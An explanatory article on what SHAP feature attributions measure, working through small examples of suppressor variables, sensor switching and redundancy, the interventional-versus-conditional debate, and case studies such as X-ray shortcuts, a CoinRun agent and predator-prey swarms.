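# Can feature attributions reveal mechanisms a model was never designed to have? Telling learned compensation from artefact

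## What does a feature attribution measure, and what counts as a mechanism?

Feature attribution methods explain a machine learning model's output by giving each of its inputs a score. For example, a bank's model might use an applicant's income, age and debts to estimate the probability of default, and an attribution gives the amount of that probability that comes from each input. The most widely used methods are called SHAP ("Shapley additive explanations") and are based on the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort. People use them to check loan decisions and medical predictions, and to find faults in models. Some researchers also read patterns in the scores as evidence of a mechanism that nobody built into the model, such as a robot's controller relying on one sensor when another becomes unreliable. Whether the scores can support such a reading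 depends on what counts as a mechanism and on what the scores measure, which is narrower than the word "explanation" suggests.

### From a model to a list of scores

A trained model is a function, $f$, that takes a list of numbers, called input features, and returns a number. A feature might be a blood-pressure reading, a pixel or a sensor signal. The model's designers choose the general form of the function (a neural network with so many layers, or an ensemble of decision trees) and an objective, usually a measure of error on a set of examples. A training algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the function until the error is small. An attribution for a case $x$ is a list of the same length as the input, in which the entry $\phi_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$ to the output $f(x)$.

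A contribution only makes sense relative to some other output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, call the starting point the reference. It may be a list of zeros, the average case or a sample of cases from the training data. Shapley's rule then treats the features as players who join a game one by one:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

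Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ features. The sum runs over every group $S$ of features that does not contain $i$, and $|S|$ is the size of the group. The value function $v(S)$ is the output we take the model to give when only the features in $S$ are available, so the difference in brackets is the change in output when feature $i$ joins the group. The fraction weights this change by the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when the features are added in a random order. So $\phi_i$ is the average change in output from adding feature $i$, over all possible orders.

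*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives an example that can be worked out by hand. A decision tree estimates a patient's risk from two symptoms. It returns 80 if the patient has both fever and cough and 0 otherwise, and the four combinations of symptoms are equally common. With no information about the patient, the average output is 20. Among patients with fever, half also have a cough, so the average is 40, and the same holds for cough. For a patient with both symptoms, whichever symptom is considered first adds 20 and the other adds 40. Each symptom's score is its average over the two orders, which is 30, and the two scores add up to the 60-point difference between the reference output of 20 and the actual output of 80.

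In every Shapley attribution, not just this example, the scores add up to the output minus the reference. Lundberg and Lee (2017), who introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call this property local accuracy. They proved that no other additive split of the output has this property and two others: missing features get a score of zero, and changing the model so that a feature matters more never lowers its score. Not every attribution method has the last property, called consistency. Lundberg and colleagues altered their tree so that a cough adds a further 10 points. The Shapley scores become 35 for cough and 30 for fever, but an older method for trees, which uses only the order of the splits, gives fever the larger share.

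The proof takes the value function as given, and there lies most of the trouble.

### What it means for an input to be absent

Most models cannot run with features missing. To compute $v(S)$, the software therefore replaces the absent features with values from other cases, called the background data, runs the model on each resulting combination and averages the outputs. The attributions depend on the choice of background. Sarpong and Commey take the function $x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). Against a reference of (0, 0), changing either input alone leaves the output at 0, so each gets half the credit. Against a reference of (1, 0), the first input has not changed, so the second gets all the credit. Both attributions are correct, because each divides up the change in output from a different reference.

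A longer dispute concerns whether the filled-in values should fit the features that are present. Interventional SHAP draws them from the background data regardless, while conditional SHAP draws them only from cases that agree with the features present:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]\qquad\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

In these formulas, $x_S$ stands for the case's own values of the features in $S$, $X_{\bar S}$ for randomly drawn values of all the other features, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using the conditional average, but because that is hard to compute, they approximated it with the interventional average by assuming that the inputs are independent. The two versions agree when that assumption is true, as in the fever example, but it is rarely true of real data.

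Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a two-input example to show how much the versions can differ. Both inputs are 0 or both are 1, with equal probability. The model returns the first input, and the second has no effect on the output. The calculation for the case (1, 1) is as follows.

| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Value with no inputs | 0.5 | 0.5 |
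| Value with the first input only | 1 | 1 |
| Value with the second input only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Value with both inputs | 1 | 1 |
| **Score of the first input** | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **Score of the second input** | 0 | 0.25 |

The two methods differ in the row for the second input alone. If the second input is 1, the first must be 1 too, and conditional SHAP credits the second input with that information. Interventional SHAP sets the first input to 0 half of the time, so the average output does not change and the second input gets zero. In general, interventional SHAP always gives zero to an input that the model does not use, whereas conditional SHAP may well give it some other value. But to calculate the zero in this example, interventional SHAP had to run the model on (0, 1), a combination that never occurs. The training data do not constrain the model's output at such off-manifold inputs.

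Janzing and colleagues conclude that the interventional version is right, because the inputs cause the model's output and the question is what happens when somebody sets them by hand. Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred the conditional version for risk management, arguing that a method should not rely on cases the data never contain. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the two sides are asking different questions, and their experiments support this. They fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to US health-survey data on 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index. Conditional SHAP still gave body mass index credit because it correlated with inputs the model did use. On loan applications, changing the features that interventional SHAP ranked highest lowered the predicted risk of default far more than changing those that conditional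 SHAP ranked highest. But when they simulated a drug response from 40 genes out of 1,000, conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40, because it spread credit to correlated genes that a sparse model did not use.

This favours interventional SHAP, at least as a default, for anyone who wants to know what a particular model does. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version for tree ensembles, also compute interventional SHAP unless the user changes the setting. A surprising score is still a reason to check which version produced it, and there are more than two. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight in a trial with 37 participants who reviewed fraud and other risk cases. None made the reviewers more accurate, although the explanations did make them more confident.

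### Interaction values

A single score per input cannot show whether the input acts alone or only in company. Fever and cough each get 30 in the example above, just as they would if the two risks simply added up. Lundberg and colleagues therefore defined SHAP interaction values. For two features $i$ and $j$, the building block is

$$\nabla_{ij}(S)=v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S),$$

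which is the effect of $i$ when $j$ is present minus the effect of $i$ when $j$ is absent. The interaction value is a weighted average of this quantity over all groups that contain neither feature, halved so that $i$ and $j$ get equal shares:

$$\Phi_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-2)!}{2\,(d-1)!}\,\nabla_{ij}(S)$$

A feature's main effect is its score minus its interaction values. For fever and cough, the building block is 80 − 40 − 40 + 20 = 20, so each symptom has an interaction value of 10 and a main effect of 20.

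Interaction values bear on compensation because a model that uses one input only when another fails cannot be a sum of separate effects. (A suppressor, an input that only cancels noise in another, can work by subtraction and leave no interaction.) But a non-zero value does not identify the kind of interaction. In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, Oh (2026) compares an OR function with both inputs on, where each input makes the other unnecessary (substitution), and an AND function with one input off, where that input disables the other (which Oh calls gating). If each input is on half of the time, independently of the other, the building block is −0.25 in both cases. In Oh's tests, interaction values alone were never enough to distinguish substitution from gating.

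### Four claims that are easy to run together

Suppose a drone's controller steers using a camera and a motion sensor, and an engineer computes SHAP values over many flights. The engineer might then claim any of the following.

1. The attributions show a pattern: the score of the motion sensor is larger on flights with a blurred image.
2. The model's output depends on its inputs in a certain way: when the image blurs, a given change in the motion signal moves the steering command further.
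3. The model computes that dependence by a certain internal route: some part of the network detects blur and turns down the image signal.
4. The world works that way: on flights with a blurred image, the motion signal really is the better guide to the drone's position.

SHAP values directly establish only a pattern in the scores. If an exactly computed interventional score differs from zero, we can safely infer that the output depends on that input somewhere, but little else about the model's behaviour follows so easily. In a linear model with weights $\beta_i$, as Chen and colleagues set out, the interventional score is $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, where $\mu_i$ is the average of feature $i$. So an input with a large positive weight scores zero when its value is average and below zero when its value is below average, even though raising it would always raise the output.

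Someone who knows that a model is linear can work out its weights from the scores, but this is not generally possible for a neural network. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that infinitely many pairs of models have the same score at a given case but respond in arbitrarily different ways to changes near it. The theorem covers SHAP and every other method whose scores add up to the output difference and which treats a purely additive model feature by feature. A reader who has only the scores may do no better than random guessing on whether the output rises or falls with an input. Practitioners still draw such conclusions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers studying clinical trials who took Shapley values close to zero to mean that the corresponding eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival result.

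The theorem concerns the worst case at a single point, whereas an engineer may have scores from thousands of flights. Many scores, computed with a known background and a known value function, narrow down what function the model could be computing, so they are indirect evidence about its behaviour. But each score is an average over runs of the model, and the engineer could examine those runs directly. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then evaluating the model repeatedly to answer it. For the drone, that means blurring the image by a set amount, varying the motion signal and recording the steering command.

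Exact SHAP values add nothing about a model's internal route beyond what its behaviour already shows, because two models that compute the same function get the same attributions whatever happens inside them. Models that behave the same can work quite differently inside. *The Clock and the Pizza*, a 2023 paper on networks trained to add numbers as on a clock face (8 + 6 = 2), reports that some of them turn the numbers into angles and add the angles, while others of similar build use a different algorithm. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner example with two small networks. One has feedback loops and the other is a simple chain, but at the moment of response their outputs follow identical probabilities for every input, so no number of such input-output trials gives any evidence about which network one has. Recording a single unit inside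 the network gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

Ordinary training produces similar differences. He and colleagues compared two training runs of one language model that differed only in their random seed and reached 99% and 97% accuracy on the same task. A single attention head, a component that moves information between words, was enough to carry the answer in one run, while the other took five. Access to the internals doesn't always settle which mechanism a model uses, either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a search for two rival algorithms in a tiny network trained on the exclusive-or function found perfect implementations of both.

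In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that even if a model predicts a phenomenon perfectly and an explanation describes the model perfectly, nothing follows about how the phenomenon works. Checking the predictions compares only outcomes, and checking the explanation examines only the model, so neither tests the phenomenon's structure. They accept that attributions can suggest hypotheses, provided that outside theory or experiment supports them. Ranking genes for further testing is one such use. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) is harsher and likens the habit of presenting a model's internal patterns as explanations of the world to pseudoscience.

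The paper on the software package *xplainfi* (2026) distinguishes a feature's importance to one fitted model, its importance to the learning algorithm, and its importance in the process that generated the data. The second is intermediate in scope and usually takes repeated retraining to measure. A finding about one drone controller may therefore not hold for others trained in the same way.

### What makes a mechanism "undesigned"

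Philosophers of science define a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised so as to produce a phenomenon, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) applies this definition to neural networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that researchers who study the internals of networks share no formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Taken strictly, the philosophers' definition fits only claims about the internal route from input to output. A wider sense is more useful for attributions, because a controller that switches between sensors matters to its owner whether or not anyone has located the switch. In this sense, a mechanism is a stable dependence of a model's output on its inputs or parts, and it is undesigned if training produced it and no designer specified it.

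A mechanism is undesigned if it appears in neither the architecture, the objective nor any hand-written rule. It is hardly controversial that such mechanisms exist. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Training can favour an undesigned mechanism. If the camera fails on some of the flights in the training data, a controller that copes with the failure makes smaller errors, so training pushes the parameters in that direction. The networks that add on a clock face are a clear example, because their designers set the task and the layers but did not choose the angles. Barez and colleagues also describe an older example, in which researchers found single neurons in text-processing networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length, although there was no explicit training signal for them.

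The boundary between designed and undesigned mechanisms is not sharp. An engineer who disables sensors at random during training, hoping to make a controller robust, wants it to compensate for missing sensors but doesn't specify how. It seems fair to call the compensation designed, but not the mechanism that produces it.

SHAP can in principle reveal such a mechanism because its calculation doesn't use the specification. It computes every term $v(S)$ by running the trained function on actual numbers, so anything the function learned in training can affect the scores, whether or not the designers intended it. But the scores can only reflect how the model behaves on the combinations of values SHAP runs it on. If the controller behaves differently in the dark, and neither the flights under study nor the background data include a dark image, the scores will not reflect that difference.

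## What does learned compensation look like in SHAP values?

A model can compensate for a poor input in at least two ways. It can use a second input to subtract the noise from the first, which statisticians call suppression, or it can switch from the first input to another. Either is learned compensation if nobody designed the model to do it. Both have examples small enough to work out by hand, but the SHAP values are much less obvious than the mechanisms.

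### Suppression

Suppose one sensor reads $x_1=z+n$, where $z$ is the quantity to predict and $n$ is noise, and a second sensor reads only the noise, $x_2=n$. Both $z$ and $n$ are normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance, and they are independent. The second sensor alone is useless for predicting $z$, because $n$ carries no information about it. With the first sensor alone, the best prediction is $x_1/2$, which leaves half of the variance of $z$ unexplained. With both sensors, $x_1-x_2$ gives $z$ exactly.

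Nobody has to tell the model to subtract. Suppose the designer chooses a linear model, $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, starts both weights at zero and trains by gradient descent on the squared error. Up to a common positive factor, the slopes of the error are

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_1}\propto 2w_1+w_2-1\qquad\qquad\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_2}\propto w_1+w_2$$

and training moves each weight against its slope. At the start the slope for $w_2$ is zero, so only $w_1$ grows. Once $w_1$ is positive, the slope for $w_2$ is positive too, and training pushes $w_2$ below zero. The weights settle only at $w_1=1$ and $w_2=-1$.

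An input like $x_2$ is a suppressor. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) uses small examples of this kind to warn brain researchers that a linear model can put a large weight on a feature with no statistical relation to the target. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) shows that the noise largely determines the direction of the weights. For instance, if the second sensor picked up the noise at half strength, its weight would have to be −2, twice the size of the informative sensor's. Kindermans and colleagues also found that in VGG16, an image-recognition network, a direction learned from the data captured more of the information in a neuron's input than the neuron's own weights did. They took this as a sign that much of the computation in deep networks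 also serves to cancel noise, although the evidence is indirect.

Models also learn such subtractions through ordinary training on larger problems. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) fitted logistic regressions to 100 synthetic datasets of 8-by-8-pixel images. They placed the signal that distinguished the two classes in the upper left and lower left corners, and a noise pattern in the upper left and upper right. The upper right therefore contained no information about the class, but a model could use it to remove noise from the upper left. At the strongest signal level, the models were almost perfectly accurate, and SHAP, computed with an allowance for correlated pixels, gave the upper right significant importance, as did most of the other methods compared.

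The two sensors' scores are easy to derive. If $z=1$ and $n=2$, the sensors read 3 and 2, and the model returns 1.

| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Value with no inputs | 0 | 0 |
| Value with $x_1=3$ only | 3 | 1.5 |
| Value with $x_2=2$ only | −2 | 0 |
| Value with both inputs | 1 | 1 |
| **Score of $x_1$** | +3 | +1.25 |
| **Score of $x_2$** | −2 | −0.25 |

When only $x_1$ is known, interventional SHAP fills in $x_2$ from the background data, where its average is zero, and gets 3 − 0 = 3. Conditional SHAP considers only cases in which the first sensor reads 3. Since signal and noise have equal variance, half of that reading is signal on average, so the value is 1.5. When only $x_2$ is known, interventional SHAP gets 0 − 2 = −2, whereas conditional SHAP gets 0, because knowing the noise does not help to predict $z$. Each score is then the average over the two orders:

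$$\phi_1^{\text{int}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(3-0)+(1-(-2))\bigr]=3\qquad\phi_2^{\text{int}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(-2-0)+(1-3)\bigr]=-2$$

$$\phi_1^{\text{cond}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(1.5-0)+(1-0)\bigr]=1.25\qquad\phi_2^{\text{cond}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(0-0)+(1-1.5)\bigr]=-0.25$$

For any $z$ and $n$, the interventional scores are $z+n$ and $-n$. When the noise rises by one unit, the first score rises by one and the second falls by one. These opposite changes reflect the subtraction. The weight on the second sensor is always −1 and only the reading it multiplies grows, so the change in its score does not mean that the model relies more on that sensor when the noise is strong.

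The conditional scores are $(3z+n)/4$ and $(z-n)/4$. The second is the suppressor's, and it is positive whenever the signal exceeds the noise. The correlation between the two scores is −0.71 for interventional SHAP and +0.45 for conditional SHAP. An analyst who tested for compensation by checking whether one score falls as the other rises would therefore find it with interventional SHAP and miss it with conditional SHAP, for the same model and data.

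Interaction values do not help much here. With interventional SHAP, the quantity they are built from is 1 − 3 − (−2) + 0 = 0, as it must be for a function that adds two terms. With conditional SHAP, it is 1 − 1.5 − 0 + 0 = −0.5, an apparent interaction that comes from the correlation between the sensors.

These results don't require the noise to cancel perfectly. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, solved a classification problem in which the noise in the two inputs is only partly correlated. The suppressor's interventional score is proportional to that correlation, so it is zero only if the noise in the two inputs is uncorrelated. The conditional score is also generally non-zero, and it depends on the value of the informative input as well.

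### Switching

A switch involves a change in what the model relies on. Suppose that sensors $a$ and $b$ both measure the same quantity, and that a health flag $q$ is 1 while $a$ works and 0 after it fails. The model has learned to return $a$ in the first case and $b$ in the second:

$$f(a,b,q)=q\,a+(1-q)\,b$$

Let the reference be $a=0$, $b=0$, $q=1$, a working sensor that reads zero. In the healthy case, both sensors read 4 and the flag is 1, as in the reference. The output then equals $a$ regardless of $b$, so $a$ gets all 4 units of attribution and $b$ and $q$ get none.

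In the failed case $a=0$, $b=4$ and $q=0$, and the model again returns 4. Changing $b$ alone from its reference value doesn't affect the output, because the flag still makes the model use $a$, and changing $q$ alone doesn't either, because $b$ is still zero. The output rises to 4 only when both change, so whichever changes second gets all the credit. Each comes second in half of the orderings, so each gets 2. The sensor $a$ is still at its reference value, so it gets 0.

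The interaction between $q$ and $b$ accounts for the whole of both scores. The building block is 4 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 4, whether or not $a$ has already joined, and with three features each of these two terms has a weight of ¼:

$$\Phi_{qb}=\tfrac14\cdot4+\tfrac14\cdot4=2$$

The main effects of $q$ and $b$ are therefore both 2 − 2 = 0. Suppression, under interventional SHAP, instead produces only main effects and no interaction.

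This clean result depends on the reference. Suppose the reference is a failed-sensor case instead, with $a=0$, $b=0$ and $q=0$. In the failed case, $b$ gets all 4 units and the flag gets none, since it has not changed. In the healthy case, $a$ and $b$ get 2 each and $q$ gets 0, as if the model were averaging the sensors. If the background data mixes healthy and failed cases, the scores are a mixture too.

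The scores also depend on the failed sensor's own reading. If $a$ sticks at 7 instead of dropping to 0, then with the original reference the scores are 3.5 for $a$, 2 for $b$ and −1.5 for $q$. The sensor the model is ignoring gets the largest score because SHAP also runs the model with the flag at its reference value of 1, where the model does use $a$. Anyone who expects a failed input to lose its credit would wrongly conclude that this model still relies on the broken sensor.

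Real controllers often have no health flag and must detect the failure from the readings. A crude version returns $a$ unless it is exactly 0, in which case it returns $b$. Against a reference of zero for both, each sensor gets 2 in the healthy case, because either reading alone would produce the output of 4. In the failed case, $b$ gets all 4. This is the textbook pattern for one input taking over from another, and this controller really does switch from $a$ to $b$.

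### Redundancy

A model can also tolerate the loss of an input without responding to the loss. If it returns the average, $(a+b)/2$, both sensors always contribute, and a failure of $a$ removes only its half. The scores for all three models are below, with the flag set to 1 in the first model's reference.

| Model | Sensor $a$ | Output | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ | Score of $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
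| Switch with a flag | works | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch with a flag | reads 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Switch without a flag | works | 4 | 2 | 2 | – |
| Switch without a flag | reads 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | – |
| Average | works | 4 | 2 | 2 | – |
| Average | reads 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | – |

After the failure, $b$ has a score of 2 in both the averaging model and the switch with a flag, so we have to compare it with the healthy case to tell the models apart. In the averaging model, the score of $b$ stays at 2 while the output drops by half. However, $b$'s share of the total rises from 50% to 100%, so a chart of percentages would make redundancy look like compensation.

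When both sensors work, the averaging model and the switch without a flag have identical scores but different interaction values. For the switch, the building block is 4 − 4 − 4 + 0 = −4, which gives an interaction value of −2. For the average, the building block is 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0, so the interaction value is also 0.

Whether training produces a switch or an average depends on the data. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) discusses the average of two inputs that are always identical. On such data, returning $a$, returning $b$, averaging them and switching between them all give the same output, so they have the same training error. A switch has a lower training error than the alternatives only if sensors fail in the training data and $a$ is the better sensor while it works. If $a$ were no better, the model could rely on $b$ throughout.

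The three mechanisms are easiest to tell apart by how much the output changes when one input increases by one unit. The change is always −1 for the suppressor and always ½ for an averaged sensor. For $b$ in the switch with a flag, it is 0 while $a$ works and 1 after $a$ fails. Only the switch changes how much it relies on an input, and SHAP values do not measure that reliance directly.

### Should a suppressor count as important?

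SHAP gives the noise sensor a score of −2 although the sensor carries no information about $z$. Researchers disagree about whether this score is a mistake.

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue that learned compensation makes the scores unfit for most of their intended purposes. They propose that a method should mark a feature as important only if the feature has a statistical association with the target, which they call the statistical association property. In one of their examples, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model adjusts for age, and age gets a score. A doctor could easily conclude, wrongly, that older patients are at greater risk. The same ambiguity affects checks for discrimination, because a hiring model with a weight on sex may be exploiting that information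 or removing the influence of sex from another input.

The sign of a score can mislead too. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) simulates patients who eat breakfast before a blood glucose test. Glucose rises with diabetes and with the carbohydrates in breakfast, and these two causes are independent. Ordinary Shapley values, calculated for the best prediction from the data, count a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes. This is correct for prediction, because the breakfast offers another explanation for a high reading, but it doesn't mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

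The opposing view, which Chen and colleagues call "true to the model", rests on Janzing and colleagues' argument for interventional SHAP, that attributions should measure the effect of setting an input by hand. On this view the score of −2 is right, because the model multiplies the second reading by −1 and a score of zero would misdescribe the model.

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what else changes when an input changes. If the noise in the world rises from 2 to 5, the sensors read 6 and 5 and the output is still 1. If an engineer overwrites only the second reading with 5, the output falls to −2. Haufe and colleagues are considering the change in the world when they question whether a model that cancels a variable can be said to use it. Janzing and colleagues are considering the overwritten input, and both descriptions of the model are accurate.

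This dispute differs from the one between interventional and conditional SHAP. Conditional SHAP is said to be "true to the data", but it gives the suppressor −0.25, so it also lacks the statistical association property. Some other methods give the suppressor no importance in the linear problem that Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues solved. One of them, Pattern, scores each input by its covariance with the model's output. For the two sensors, the covariance of $x_2$ with $x_1-x_2=z$ is zero.

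Martin and Haufe instead change the Shapley formula to treat the other inputs as set by hand rather than observed. Breakfast then scores zero, and the information it provides counts towards the glucose reading it helps to interpret. For the two sensors, with the noise as a cause of the first reading, the formula gives $x_1$ a score of 1.25 and $x_2$ a score of zero, so the scores no longer add up to the output of 1. The method also requires a diagram of what causes what, which is rarely available outside simulations.

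A serious objection to requiring each input to be associated with the target on its own is that some inputs matter only in combination. Raskutti and colleagues give the example of two independent coin flips and a target that is 1 if exactly one comes up heads. Neither flip alone is associated with the target, but together they determine it, so it would be odd to call both unimportant. Martin and Haufe accept that looking at inputs one at a time is not enough, which is why they keep the Shapley average over groups.

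### What the dispute means for a search for compensation

Raskutti and colleagues treat the different meanings of importance as different questions, each with its own definition of an irrelevant feature. Four of their definitions apply to the examples above. For the switch, we assume in the table that $a$ is the more accurate sensor while it works, that it fails at random moments, and that a failed reading looks like any other.

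| | Suppressor $x_2$ | Flag $q$ | Backup sensor $b$ | One of two identical inputs, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associated with the target by itself | no | no | yes | yes |
| Adds information once the other inputs are known | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Lowest achievable error rises without it | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Changing it alone can change the output | yes | yes | yes | yes |

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) defines an important feature as one whose absence makes the model worse. By that definition, the suppressor is important because the error rises without it, and the redundant copy is not. Haufe and colleagues would count the copy as important, but not the suppressor.

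The first row is a problem for anyone looking for compensation. The health flag indicates when to trust a sensor but carries no information about the quantity being measured, so it fails the association test, as the suppressor does. A method that satisfied the test would give zero to both, yet these are the inputs that reveal the subtraction and the switch. Interventional SHAP is therefore better for detecting that a model compensates. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may simply want to know which inputs a model uses, for instance to remove the rest.

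But interventional SHAP addresses only the last row, where all four inputs get the same answer, so it cannot identify the role an input plays. Suppose a model predicts profit as revenue minus costs, and revenue and costs are independent. With averages of zero and values of 3 and 2, the interventional scores are +3 and −2, exactly as for the two sensors. Here, however, the second input is itself informative about the target and does not cancel noise. Haufe and colleagues make the general point that the same weights mean different things on different data. *Feature salience* (2026) applies this to watermarks in images, where attributions alone cannot distinguish a model that filters out the watermark from one that uses it as a shortcut.

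Removing an input also cannot show whether it is a suppressor. The usual check on an attribution is to delete the highly scored inputs and measure how much worse the model gets. As Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues point out, a model that depends on a suppressor gets worse without it, so this check will confirm that the suppressor matters, just as it would confirm that costs matter to profit. To call $x_2$ a suppressor, an analyst must know from the data, not from SHAP values, that it is unrelated to the target and related to the noise in another input.

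## What undesigned behaviour have attributions brought to light?

Researchers have used attributions to find undesigned behaviour in image classifiers, game-playing agents and aircraft controllers. In the well-supported cases, the attribution pointed to an input, and researchers then tested its effect by changing the input or the model. Claims that a model compensates for a failure are much rarer and have weaker evidence.

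### Shortcuts in X-ray models

The most familiar discovery is the shortcut, a feature that gives the right answer in the training data for the wrong reason. One image classifier, for example, recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. A more serious case arose during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many groups trained networks to detect the disease in chest X-rays and reported very high accuracy. In 2021 Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee showed that such networks did much worse on X-rays from new hospitals. The positive and negative training images had come largely from different sources, so a network could tell them apart by recognising the source.

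The drop in accuracy showed that something was wrong, and attributions helped to identify the cause. Pixel-by-pixel maps of the scores highlighted parts of the lungs, but also the image edges and the letters radiographers add to mark the patient's left or right side. DeGrave and colleagues then swapped these letters between positive and negative images, and the networks' outputs shifted. The swap is stronger evidence than the maps, but without the maps the researchers would have had little reason to try it.

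### An agent that plays a video game

A 2020 study went further and edited the network it examined, which played a game called CoinRun. In the game, a character runs and jumps past enemies and circular saws to reach a coin. The network received a small image of the screen and a reward for collecting the coin, but nobody told it what a saw or an enemy looked like. Besides choosing actions, it estimated its chance of completing the level. The researchers used an attribution method other than SHAP to divide this estimate among features in one of the network's hidden layers. Several matched objects in the game, such as coins, saws and enemies moving left.

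The features helped explain some odd moments. In one, the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step, apparently because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. To test their interpretation, the researchers edited the weights so that the network could no longer use the saw feature, and separately did the same for enemies moving left. If the features did what the attributions suggested, each edited network should collide with the corresponding object but otherwise play normally. The table shows how often each network failed over 10,000 levels, by cause.

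| Network | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Without the saw feature | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Without the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

The prediction held up well. Enemies can turn round, which may explain the extra collisions with those moving right. But the researchers also made the saws invisible in the game, and the original network then failed because of them in 32% of levels, far more often than the edited network, which lacked the saw feature. The edited network must therefore have had another way to detect saws, which the attributions had missed.

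The features were this clear only in a network trained on many different levels. After training on just 100 fixed levels, the features mostly picked out irrelevant background objects, and the estimate of success rose smoothly through each level. The researchers took the smooth rise as a sign that the network had memorised how long each level lasts.

### Prey that form groups

The X-ray and CoinRun cases concerned what a network recognises. *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (Mi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines why simulated prey form groups when nothing rewards them for it. In the main experiment, predators chase prey across a plane with no walls, where an agent that leaves on one side reappears on the other. A predator gains 1 point when it touches a prey, and the prey loses 1. The only other term in the reward is a small penalty for movement, 0.01 times the acceleration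 plus 0.1 times the turning rate.

Each agent observes its own position, velocity and heading, and the relative positions and headings of up to six predators and six prey, in order of distance. A small neural network computes a turning rate and an acceleration from these inputs. After training, the prey align their headings even when no predators are present, but they move closer together only when there are predators.

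The prey visibly formed groups, and a 2023 study had already shown that survival pressure alone can produce this behaviour. But it was still unclear which inputs the prey respond to and how their responses produce a group. Mi and colleagues computed SHAP values for 50 prey over 500 time steps, using 100 random background cases. The relative position of the nearest predator had the largest effect on turning, while no input had much effect on acceleration. When they then fixed the acceleration at its maximum, the prey still formed compact groups. This supports the SHAP result for acceleration, since the groups evidently don't depend on prey speeding up or slowing down in response to what they observe.

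SHAP also gave different scores to the horizontal and vertical components of the predator's position, which is odd because the world has no preferred direction. Mi and colleagues suggest that the recorded flights favoured some directions, and that scores depend on context. In a less symmetrical world, a reader could easily have mistaken the difference for a learned strategy.

Mi and colleagues also retrained the prey with some inputs masked, using 20 random seeds. The prey still aligned and formed groups without their neighbours' headings, but lost all coordination without relative positions. These results don't fully confirm their claim that the SHAP ranking reflects causes and not just correlations. SHAP had singled out the nearest predator, while the retraining removed relative positions in general, so prey that relied mainly on each other's positions would have failed in the same way.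 As *Machine Learning of Vertical Fluxes by Unresolved Midlatitude Mesoscale Processes* (2026) points out, retraining also solves the learning problem anew without the input, so it doesn't directly test how the original prey used that input.

The most informative tool was a map of the trained network's responses. Mi and colleagues placed a virtual prey, invisible to the other agents, at each point of the plane and recorded how the network would make it turn. The turning rate changed abruptly along the boundaries of the predators' Voronoi diagram, which divides the plane into one region per predator, containing all the points closer to that predator than to any other. The real prey gathered on these boundaries. Their distance from the nearest boundary settled at about 0.05 in the simulation's units, compared with about 0.10 for three standard hand-written swarm models. The prey drifted off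 the boundaries when the predators moved, but returned within 30 seconds of the predators stopping.

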